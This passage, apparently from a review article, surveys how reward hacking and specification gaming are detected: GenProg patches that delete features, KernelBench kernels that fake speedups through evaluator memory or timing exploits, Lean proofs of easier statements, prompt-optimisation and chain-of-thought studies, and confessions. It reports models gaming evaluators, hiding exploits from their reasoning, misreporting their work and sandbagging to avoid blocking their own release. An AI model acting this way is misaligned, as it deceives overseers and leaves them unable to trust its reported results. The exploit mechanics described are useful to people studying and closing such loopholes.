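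Their other two tests used *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*. From the heat maps, the researchers thought enemies were brighter when close to the player, which would fit an agent that had learned to avoid them. Measurements showed no substantial relationship. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations between distance and brightness were between −0.063 and 0.039.

The maps were also bright on the displayed score, which an agent shouldn't need in order to play. Changing the display at random made the agent play worse, so the agent did depend on the score somehow. But the score was about as bright on the maps when a change hurt play a lot as when it hurt play only a little. The maps showed that the score was worth investigating, but they could not show how the agent used it.

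Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but not for explaining it. They recommend stating which objects are bright on the heat map, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results, so that an experiment could refute each claim. Researchers can then change the game and see whether the prediction holds.

Their experiments don't rule out that the maps were faithful. Each game had one trained agent, and the agent in *Breakout* may really have learned to use tunnels only in certain places. In that case the map was faithful, and the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels was wrong. For someone looking for a loophole, though, it makes little difference whether the error was in the map or in how it was read.

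The objection applies to the 2018 account of *Pong* and to Lapuschkin and colleagues' view that brightness on the *Breakout* tunnel revealed the agent's strategy. It doesn't apply to their findings about the source tag and the padding, because they tested both by changing the pictures.

### Work since 2025

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to this objection in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the heat-map brightness on each object over many frames, so they can compare agents by numbers instead of a few chosen pictures. They then test whether these numbers predict behaviour, and repeat the main results with other ways of making heat maps.

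In *Breakout*, they trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms and changed the colour of the bricks. All the figures are approximate.

| Algorithm | Share of brightness on bricks | Final score | Effect of new brick colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 60% | 200 | Almost complete failure |
| QR-DQN | 60% | 400 | Almost complete failure |
| A2C and PPO | 20% | 400 | Little change |

The share of brightness on the bricks revealed a problem with QR-DQN that its score would not have revealed, since A2C and PPO scored about the same. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which the agents hardly used, had no measurable effect.

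Beylier and colleagues also added a second ball to *Pong*. When the agents earned a reward for bouncing the second ball off the paddle, the maps were brighter on that ball than on the ball used to win points. In trials where the agents could reach only one of the two, they usually went for the second ball. When bouncing the second ball earned nothing, the agents still paid it some attention and sometimes went for it.

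Another of their tests is less convincing. They trained a simulated arm to press coloured buttons and suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were, because it relied more on the position of its joints than on vision. They then trained new arms with buttons that moved, and these relied more on seeing the buttons. But the new task was also much harder: the average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 on the original task. Moving the buttons for the arms they had already trained would have been a more direct test.

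A person also has to list the objects before the method can add up the brightness on each. Totals for the ball, paddles and score would omit hint pixels or padding that nobody listed. Grouping whole heat maps doesn't need a list, so it may be better for finding unknown faults, while totals for each object may be better for checking a specific suspicion.

Blüml and colleagues put less trust in heat maps and argue that only changing the game can expose a shortcut. They released more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals. One variation stops the cars on a road that the agent has to cross. If an agent fails on a simpler version, added difficulty can't be the reason, as it could be on a harder one.

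One study compared people and agents on one variation of each of 15 games. People's scores rose in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the best deep network in the comparison, lost more than half its performance in 10. The agents built on named concepts were more robust, losing less than 30% in 9 games, but they also had large drops in many games where the rules or movements had changed.

The researchers chose these variations because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often a random simplification would cause a failure. A drop in performance also doesn't identify its cause. An agent that can't cross a road when the cars are stationary depends in some way on their movement, but we need an explanation to learn how. Explanations and altered games therefore work best together, with the explanation used to decide what to alter.

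Researchers rarely know why a trained network behaves as it does, so they cannot check whether an explanation is correct. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes using the Atari console as a test case, because its workings are complex but fully known. A method that explained the console incorrectly would be hard to trust on a network. A correct explanation would be encouraging, but the console and a trained network may be too different for that success to carry over.

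Shortcuts like the one in *Pong* also occur in newer agents that use tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned through reinforcement learning to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt instead of what the task required. The shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task was below about 80%. That threshold comes from artificial datasets and may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests checking first for features that almost always accompany the right answer, as the opponent's paddle accompanied the ball. The study also found signs that agents become more prone to these shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. Adding a reward based on whether each task needed the tool removed the shortcuts without making the agents worse at the tasks.

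## Programs, proofs and prompts that people can read

People can have an optimiser search among solutions whose method is written out, such as computer programs, formal proofs or instructions in English, instead of trying to explain a network's unreadable weights from outside. The text of the solution is then a first explanation of it, and a reader can delete a line and see how the score changes.

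This may reduce performance, because the best solution may have no short description. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off. It reports results on 67 mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model edits programs and an evaluator scores them. In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve writes a program that constructs an answer for a problem of any size. In "search mode", it writes a program that searches for one good answer within a time limit. The researchers used search mode when they only wanted the best answer, and they acknowledge that its programs are hard to interpret, although people can still study the answers. But searching among programs can also help the optimiser find good mathematical objects, because many of them have short descriptions as code.

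### Three ways to pass GenProg's tests

GenProg, which repairs programs by evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Its flawed repair of a sorting program was easy to diagnose from the code, because the program returned an empty list whatever the input. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

Lehman and colleagues describe two other GenProg exploits. In one experiment, researchers compared each program's output with target outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found them still clearly broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and with the files missing, that program and all its peers received perfect scores. For most of the perfect scorers, the cause of the score was in another program's code, so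 someone who read only one of them would have found a broken program and no exploit.

In the other experiment, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. A reader can easily see an instruction to sleep, but has to know how the limit works to understand why sleeping helps.

### Patches that deleted the feature

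These are anecdotes, but *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the published repairs of GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. The first three columns of figures count faults in real software, and the last counts individual patches.

| System | Reported as repaired | Had a patch that passed the tests | Had a correct patch | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion |
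|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Most of the reported repairs did not produce the right output on the test inputs. Some test scripts accepted a patch as long as the program finished without reporting an error. Most of the patches that did produce the right output removed a piece of the program that the tests barely covered. Some removed features that users wanted, and others introduced security vulnerabilities.

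Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali is a useful test of whether deletion explains the earlier successes, because if it does, a system that only deletes should be able to match them. Kali found passing patches for 27 faults and correct ones for 3, so it did at least as well as the more complicated systems.

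They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed each wrong patch, and it produced no patches. Closing the loopholes didn't lead GenProg to proper repairs, possibly because its search space contained very few.

In an earlier study, developers maintained some of GenProg's patches as accurately as human patches and with less effort. Qi and colleagues think this is less surprising given that most of the patches just delete something, and they found no indication that any of the developers had noticed the patches were wrong. The developers weren't asked about that, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will spot an exploit because the code is easy to follow.

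Deleting code is not always an exploit. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from the PHP programming language in which the developers fixed a bug by removing an entire condition, and Kali's patch was equivalent to theirs. Qi and colleagues report that even Kali's wrong patches often show which lines need to change.

### Fast code that skipped the work

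Language models now write the candidate programs in many evolutionary searches. One popular task is to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. The KernelBench benchmark checks whether a new kernel gives the same output as a reference program and measures how much faster it runs.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said could make such code 10 to 100 times faster. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user read some of the kernels and found that the system had avoided the correctness check by exploiting how the evaluator used memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's apology, in which it confirmed the exploit and promised to revise its results. Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification,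 and Optimization* (2025), includes kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, explains a memory bug of this kind. The evaluator ran the reference program immediately before the new kernel, and the new kernel's output went into the same memory. If the correct output were 1,000 numbers and the kernel calculated only the first 100, the other 900 would still be there from the reference program, so the whole output would look right. The researchers fixed this by running the new kernel first.

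Anyone who reads such a kernel can see that it covers only part of the output. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists other exploits that are just as visible, including kernels that do nothing and programs that define a new kernel but never call it.

Timing exploits are harder to spot. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at once. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes code that distorted the timing by creating extra streams. The measured speedup was 18-fold, although the calculation was no faster. According to the paper, finding such exploits often takes careful human inspection.

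*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a subtler version, in which a feature that records a sequence of operations for later replay creates its own stream, which some software libraries do not account for. A reader who didn't know this could understand every line of the program and still miss the exploit. An exploit depends on the evaluator as well as the solution, so a reviewer should read the evaluator's code too.

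Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators in mathematics. One weakness was checking a condition such as positivity at separate points when it was supposed to hold everywhere. To illustrate, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere else. The 10 in the formula matches the spacing of the checks, and a reader who knows the spacing should find that suspicious. A list of the function's values at the eleven points would reveal nothing.

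Another AlphaEvolve project, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), evolved a short function to measure progress in a problem from algebraic geometry. The most time-consuming part was revising the evaluator until it matched the mathematical goal.

### Requirements that hold because nothing happens

The empty list passed GenProg's test because "every pair of neighbours is in order" is true of a list with no pairs. Engineers have the same problem when they use software to check a design against a formal specification, a requirement written in logic.

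A standard example is "every request is eventually granted", or in symbols

G(request → F grant),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "at that moment or later". Suppose an optimiser designs the controller for a shared printer and can decide when the printer accepts requests. A controller that never accepts one satisfies the formula, because there is never a request to grant. This is vacuous satisfaction. More generally, a design satisfies a requirement vacuously if some part of the requirement makes no difference to the verdict.

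Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced an automatic check for this in 1997. The check replaces part of the formula with whatever makes the requirement hardest to meet, then runs the verification again. It would replace "grant" with "false", as if no grant ever happened, or "request" with "true", as if there were always a request. If the harder requirement still holds, the replaced part did not affect the result.

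| Controller | Original requirement | With "grant" replaced by "false" | With "request" replaced by "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accepts a request and never grants one | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Grants at regular intervals, whether or not anyone asks | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Grants only the requests it receives | Holds | Fails | Fails |

All three controllers pass the original test. The first replacement exposes the one that accepts no requests. The second identifies the one that follows a timetable, which also satisfies the formula vacuously but might be a good design. As with the counterfactuals for diets, a person has to decide whether the part that made no difference should have mattered.

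Beer and colleagues reported that when engineers first verified a new hardware design, about 20% of requirements typically passed vacuously. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the requirement or the assumptions about the design's environment.

### Correct proofs of easier statements

If a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct, but it is easy to write a formal statement that doesn't mean what people wanted to prove. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may not mean the same thing.

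In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, the Lean version of a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The question is about sets of whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether, for any such set, every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the numbers in the set, with each power used at most once.

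Aristotle proved that the answer is yes, but the statement allowed the zeroth power of each number, which is 1. Erdős had posed the question in this form himself. In an earlier paper, he and three colleagues had asked a harder version without the 1s, which Aristotle's proof did not settle.

With the 1s included, a short argument is enough. The powers of 3, 4 and 7, in order, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. If each power is at most one more than the sum of all those before it, the sums cover every whole number. For any power x in the list, the powers of a single number d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 over all the chosen numbers, so the powers smaller than x add up to at least x − 1, and x is therefore at most one more than the sum of those before it.

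A reader can see from this proof that the statement is easier than the other version. Removing the 1s lowers the total by 1 for each chosen number, so the total may no longer reach x − 1. The argument also works when all the chosen numbers are even, although without the 1s any sum of their powers would be even. The harder version therefore includes a condition on common factors. This proof doesn't need one, which is a clue that it is about a different question.

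Another Erdős problem had a simpler loophole. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b at least a fixed fraction of n, such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, while a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. Setting a = n satisfies the literal statement, because both products are then n! × b!. If a proof started by setting a = n, a reader could see the loophole in its first line. Mathematicians added upper limits on a and b to exclude such answers, and in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, proved a version with those limits.

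In early 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its mathematics agent Aletheia had attempted 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so faulty translation into Lean did not cause the mismatches.

The vacuity check has a counterpart for theorems. If the assumptions of a theorem contradict each other, they imply anything, including the desired conclusion. A reviewer can ask the system to prove something absurd, such as 0 = 1, from the same assumptions. If the system succeeds, the original proof is no evidence that the intended problem has been solved. The reviewer can also look for assumptions that the proof never uses. An unused assumption that seemed essential is a reason to reread the statement, although some theorems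 do hold more generally than people expected.

Another safeguard is to check formulas against calculated examples. When AlphaEvolve found new constructions in a geometry problem over finite number systems, Georgiev and colleagues asked another AI system, Deep Think, for a formula giving the constructions' size. They compared its formulas with the actual sizes for several primes before trusting the proofs. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare, and the proof was too difficult for the system that translated proofs into Lean, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

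### Instructions that describe the exploit

Reinforcement learning stores what a language model has learned in its weights. Prompt optimisation instead searches for better instructions without changing the weights, so whatever is learned ends up in text. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested whether this text would reveal exploits of three planted loopholes.

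They used an existing method called GEPA, which needs two language models. One does the tasks by following a set of instructions, and the other reads ten of its attempts with their scores and rewrites the instructions. If the new version scores better on the same ten tasks, GEPA tests it on more tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates to rewrite again. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest average score.

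The first setting used multiple-choice questions. Half of them included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a black square next to one option, and the faulty reward function favoured following the hint. In the second, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and notes from past conversations showed whether they trusted AI blindly or were sceptical. The reward function favoured agreeing with trusting users and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones. In the third, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The grader read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

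The table shows the best prompt for each setting, with scores from 0 to 1. For the first setting, it uses the version with the black square.

| Setting | Faulty reward | True reward | Exploit rate where an exploit was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Trusting and sceptical users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

All three prompts describe the exploit openly. The first contains an instruction to pick the option with the black square whatever the question. The second has separate strategies for "the believer" and "the skeptic", and includes a rule against casting doubt on a believer's ideas. The third includes the line "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

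Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model by reinforcement learning on the same faulty rewards. For cases where a model had used the exploit, they asked a language model whether the exploit was described in the prompt (for prompted models) or in the reasoning written before the answer (for trained models). Among models that often used the exploit, the prompts described it more reliably than the reasoning did in all three settings. The gap was largest in word chains, where the exploit was described in 93% of cases by prompts from runs with instructions to look for exploits, and in 1% by the trained models' reasoning.

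The comparison favours prompts in two ways. First, the researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, so there was little need for the reasoning to mention them. They expect no such advantage for complicated exploits in coding. Second, most runs asked the rewriting model to find exploits, because it seemed reluctant to suggest them otherwise. Without that request, only one run in each of the second and third settings produced prompts with exploit rates above 60%. The word-chain run's prompts described the exploit in 32% of cases, a much weaker result but still well above 1%.

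The results also depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 5 replaced GPT-5 as the judge on a sample of the texts, the two models disagreed about 18% of the reasoning records but only 4.2% of the prompts. An instruction is usually easier to classify than reasoning that only leans towards the exploit.

Prompts may be less effective than training. In two of the three settings, no prompt matched reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts at the tasks. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the method, had reported that prompts beat reinforcement learning by 10% on average on four other tasks. The performance lost by using a readable prompt instead of training therefore seems to vary a lot between tasks.

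Prompts can be used even when training works better. Biddulph and Carroll gave the model that rewrites prompts examples of a trained model's answers and asked it for instructions that would reproduce them. This significantly raised the prompts' scores in word chains. The resulting prompt is a readable set of instructions for imitating the trained model, but the trained model may reach the same answers in another way.

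### Deleting the offending instructions

Once a prompt describes an exploit, someone can delete that part. Biddulph and Carroll told a language model which exploit to remove and had it make the deletion. In all three settings, the exploit became less common and the true reward rose, while the faulty reward fell. This also supports the explanation, because it confirms that the deleted lines had been producing the behaviour.

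Some prompts still encouraged the exploit in less obvious ways. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy answers from a fake grading script more often. Another included an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice wording like this.

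One of their published examples suggests that this takes care. The word-chain task asked for set phrases whose meaning goes beyond the individual words, such as "fast food". After the deletions, one prompt still told the model that ordinary pairs such as "the car" were "acceptable and high-scoring". That looks like a second way to get a high score from the grader without doing the task. The language model making the deletions was told to remove only the exploit it knew about, so it left this one in.

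A prompt can also misdescribe what the model does. Among prompts that rarely led to the exploit, the judge flagged 30 of 56 in the first setting, 2 of 47 in the second and 2 of 39 in the third. Most of the 30 contained an instruction to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, which the user's message said not to rely on. The model often followed the user's message, so the instruction was present in the prompt but didn't explain the model's behaviour.

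An optimised prompt shows only what the optimisation added, so reading it can miss a bad habit the model already had. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt. The optimisation did not need to add an instruction to produce this behaviour, so reading the prompts would not have revealed it.

### Solutions that are readable only in name

Text in a familiar language may still be too long or obscure to understand. The best prompt for trusting and sceptical users was 3,537 characters long, and much of it concerned tone and formatting. Long prompts can contain useless instructions, much as evolved solutions contain hitch-hikers. Biddulph and Carroll therefore had a language model repeatedly propose passages to cut, and measured the score after each cut. They could shorten prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of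 the score, and the shorter versions described the exploit just as often. In word chains, cutting a prompt from 1,787 characters to 663 raised the score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65.

The same approach would help with programs. Qi and colleagues found that many of the patches they examined looked complicated but had the same effect as deleting one line or block. A reviewer who sees the simplified version is more likely to notice that the patch removes a feature.

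Some solutions are hard to simplify. In another finite geometry problem, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction built from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians found a better construction by simplifying the idea themselves, which took expertise that most reviewers would not have. Other prompt optimisers search over tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, and can produce effective prompts that make no sense to a reader.

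Readers can miss a fault even in a short, clear text if they are looking for something else. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on school mathematics problems with its official starting prompt, which asked for the final answer before the working, so the model committed to an answer before reasoning. GEPA's rewriting model repeatedly attributed the errors to the arithmetic, the clarity of the instructions or the output format in general, but never to the order, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Liu and colleagues then tried a method that works through a prewritten list of common faults and occasionally restarts from a blank prompt, which reached 87.57%.

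## Reading the reasoning and reports of language models

Language models also write about their own work, and a reviewer can look for exploits in that text. In an example from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. Before answering, the model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. This worked because the weaker model scoring the letters was bad at counting. When asked afterwards how well it had followed the instructions, the model reported that it had missed the word counts.

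A reviewer could have learned about this exploit from the model's reasoning (its "chain of thought"), its later report, or a second model that read the record. But a model can use a loophole without writing about it, its later report can be wrong, and the second model can be fooled, as the scorer was here.

### Whether the reasoning mentions the exploit

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted loopholes to see whether models would mention using them. They used multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, a design that Biddulph and Carroll later borrowed, and rewarded the model for following the hints. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues built on this design in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). They write that Chen's experiments showed that models can learn to exploit such hints systematically while rarely mentioning them.

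Turpin and colleagues experimented on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using seven kinds of cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. During reinforcement learning, 90% of the questions contained a cue, and the researchers rewarded the model for following it. To test whether a cue had decided an answer, they changed the cue to favour a different option and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

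After this training, the model followed the cues more than 99% of the time. Its reasoning acknowledged their influence in only 11% of those cases, up slightly from 8% before the training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar pattern in more advanced reasoning models, where reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints without a matching increase in how often they disclose it.

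A model can copy such hints without doing any calculation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, made the hints harder to use by replacing an answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The model took longer to learn the exploit but eventually earned almost the full reward. It now had to do the calculation in its reasoning, where a monitoring model that had missed the use of direct hints could detect it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, reports that models often reveal exploits that take several steps of reasoning but frequently leave out more direct ones.

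Agents' reasoning may not reveal their exploits, even though these can take many steps. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI asked 2026 models to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking certain rules. The models often did not reason about their cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that broke the rules, because it decides for itself how much to write before each action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

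*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of exploits by 32% to 170%. The trained models also commented more often on the circumstances that made an exploit possible, for example that they could score well on a task whose description was missing. The researchers could not tell whether the trained models thought about these circumstances more or only wrote down what the earlier models had left out, so the extra comments don't necessarily mean that the trained models were more honest.

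### What models report when asked

A reviewer can also ask the model whether it did anything prohibited or suspicious. In UK AISI's tests, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which the institute thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

*aleval do language models lie about reward hacking* reports better results for some models on 103 coding tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro used an exploit on 95 of the tasks and GPT-5.4 on 83, and both acknowledged it every time. Grok 4.20 lied in 60% of the cases where it used an exploit, but there were only five such cases, too few to estimate its usual rate. The researchers suggest that the models that always acknowledged their exploits were confused about the task, not trying to deceive anyone. That may also explain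 why these results differ from UK AISI's, since a model has little reason to hide something it thinks is allowed.

A model can give a false report without planning to mislead. *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes models that misrepresented their work after reasoning that contained little more than a note to summarise what they had done, so reading that reasoning alone would give no warning that the summary was false. Across many models, those that cheated more as agents also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The researchers treat this as weak evidence of a general tendency to produce plausible but unfounded text.

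A model's admission of an exploit is more useful than a denial, because a reviewer can usually check the record for that exploit. After a denial, the reviewer still has to check the whole record.

### Training a model to say what influenced it

Turpin and colleagues tried to make the model's reasoning more truthful before reinforcement learning began. They collected questions where a cue had changed the model's answer but its reasoning didn't mention the cue. They took the model's reasoning for the same questions without the cue, and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it to follow the cue and say so. Training on these examples taught the model to acknowledge a cue's influence. They used only two kinds of cue in this stage so they could test the model on the other five.

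For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to ignore cues. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded following cues. If c is the share of answers that follow a cue and v is the share of those answers that mention the cue's influence, the rate of unmentioned exploits is c(1 − v). The table gives averages for the five cues that were new to the model.

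| Training before reinforcement learning | Answers that followed the cue | Of these, share that mentioned its influence | Unmentioned exploits, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | Over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| To mention cues | Over 99% | 94% | 6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to ignore cues had the fewest unmentioned exploits, at 2.5% of answers compared with 6% for the model trained to mention cues. But reinforcement learning with the faulty reward then trained the model that had ignored cues to follow them again, and it almost never mentioned them. Training to mention cues was more durable because a model could follow a cue, mention it and still receive the reward.

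The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because by the end the model was claiming to be influenced almost every time. These claims were usually true in this environment, where the model followed nearly every cue, but they would be much less useful elsewhere. To account for this, the researchers averaged how often the model mentioned a cue that had influenced it and how often it correctly didn't mention one that hadn't. Guessing would give 50%. The average peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning and later fell to 57%.

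The mentions also became less informative. Early on, the model often gave both the answer suggested by the cue and the answer its own analysis supported. Later it mostly just mentioned that there was a cue, so a reader couldn't tell what it would have answered without it.

Turpin and colleagues also warn that teaching a model to discuss exploits might lead it to find complicated ones it would otherwise have missed. They tested one small model on fairly similar cues, so it is unclear whether the method would work for unfamiliar exploits in long coding tasks.

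### Rewarding honesty separately

OpenAI's method trains the report that a model writes after its answer, which OpenAI calls a confession, rather than the model's reasoning. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to an exploit keeps the reward it got from the exploit.

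In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a programming task to explain why this should work. Suppose an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the reward for the answer favours the trick. Suppose also that the judge accepts a false confession 50% of the time and an honest one 90% of the time (the 90% is illustrative). If each success earns one point, the average totals are as follows.

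| What the model does | Rewards kept separate | An admission cancels the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the trick and admits it | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Uses the trick and denies it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Admitting the trick brings more reward than hiding it only when the task and the report are rewarded separately. Even then, an honest attempt followed by an honest report would receive only 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, so the model still has a reason to use the trick. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

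The argument depends on honest confessions being easier to verify than false ones. Barak and colleagues think they usually are, because a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, and checking one specific fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model failed to comply and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. Read literally, this is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of failures that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had failed to comply in half of all cases, that share would be 8.8%.

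The word-count experiment is stronger evidence for the theory. The same weak judge scored both the letters and the confessions. As training continued, the model learned to fool the judge about the letters, and the judge caught fewer of its failures. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. However, miscounted sentences are easy to verify once someone has pointed them out.

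A critical reply on the forum LessWrong, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, accepts that honesty is probably the easiest course for models today but argues that this is unlikely to last. If a model claims that its answer is fine, checking the claim is as hard as checking the answer. A model that can predict which false claims its judge will accept may therefore gain little by confessing.

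Confessions also depend on the model recognising what it did. OpenAI found that almost all unconfessed failures came from genuine confusion, such as unclear instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. This suggests that deception was rare, but a model that mistakes a loophole for a proper solution will still report success.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. In most tests, the trained model was more likely to state clearly that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. The exception was a test in which a high score would prevent the model's release, which gave it a reason to perform badly on purpose. In that test, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which is the most important part for someone looking for a loophole.

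In the same post, the researchers gave monitors confessions, reasoning or both, mostly to test whether the monitors could tell when a hint or bias had influenced an answer. Monitors with confessions often did worse than those with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. The researchers consider these tests a poor match for confessions, which are about broken instructions. They add that a confession answers only the questions in its format, while reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But confessions work even when the model writes no reasoning before its answer.

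### Cutting the reasoning short

Another method, from Wang and colleagues, doesn't rely on the model admitting that it used a loophole. They reason that using a loophole is usually easier than doing the task, so a model that uses one should be able to earn its reward early. They cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The area under the resulting curve is high if the model earns the reward early.

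The table shows invented results for two responses to a maths problem that both end with the right answer.

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.175 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The method flags a response if its area is larger than the model's average before reinforcement learning. If that average were 0.3, the method would flag only the copied answer here.

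In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. One question asked how many ways seven books could be arranged under certain conditions, and the answer was 48. The model's reasoning looked like an ordinary solution but ended with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, when the product is 96. A reader who checked the arithmetic would have noticed the error but might have taken it for a careless mistake.

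To find out which responses really were exploits, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. They then compared methods by their F1 score, which is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of flagged responses that are exploits and R is the share of exploits that the method flags. In one comparison, the shortened-reasoning test scored nearly 1.0 on maths, while a monitor that read the full reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming tasks, the scores were 0.6 and less than 0.1. The programming prompts had even told the model to say so if it used the leaked solution.

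Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), one of whom was on the earlier team, repeated the comparison in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. The shortened-reasoning test scored about 0.6 on both logic questions and code, while the monitor scored about 0.4 on logic questions and 0.1 on code. On maths, neither method scored above 0.53 early in training. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal gradients, did better than both. Both papers used Qwen2.5 models from 2024 as monitors, so a current model might read the reasoning better.

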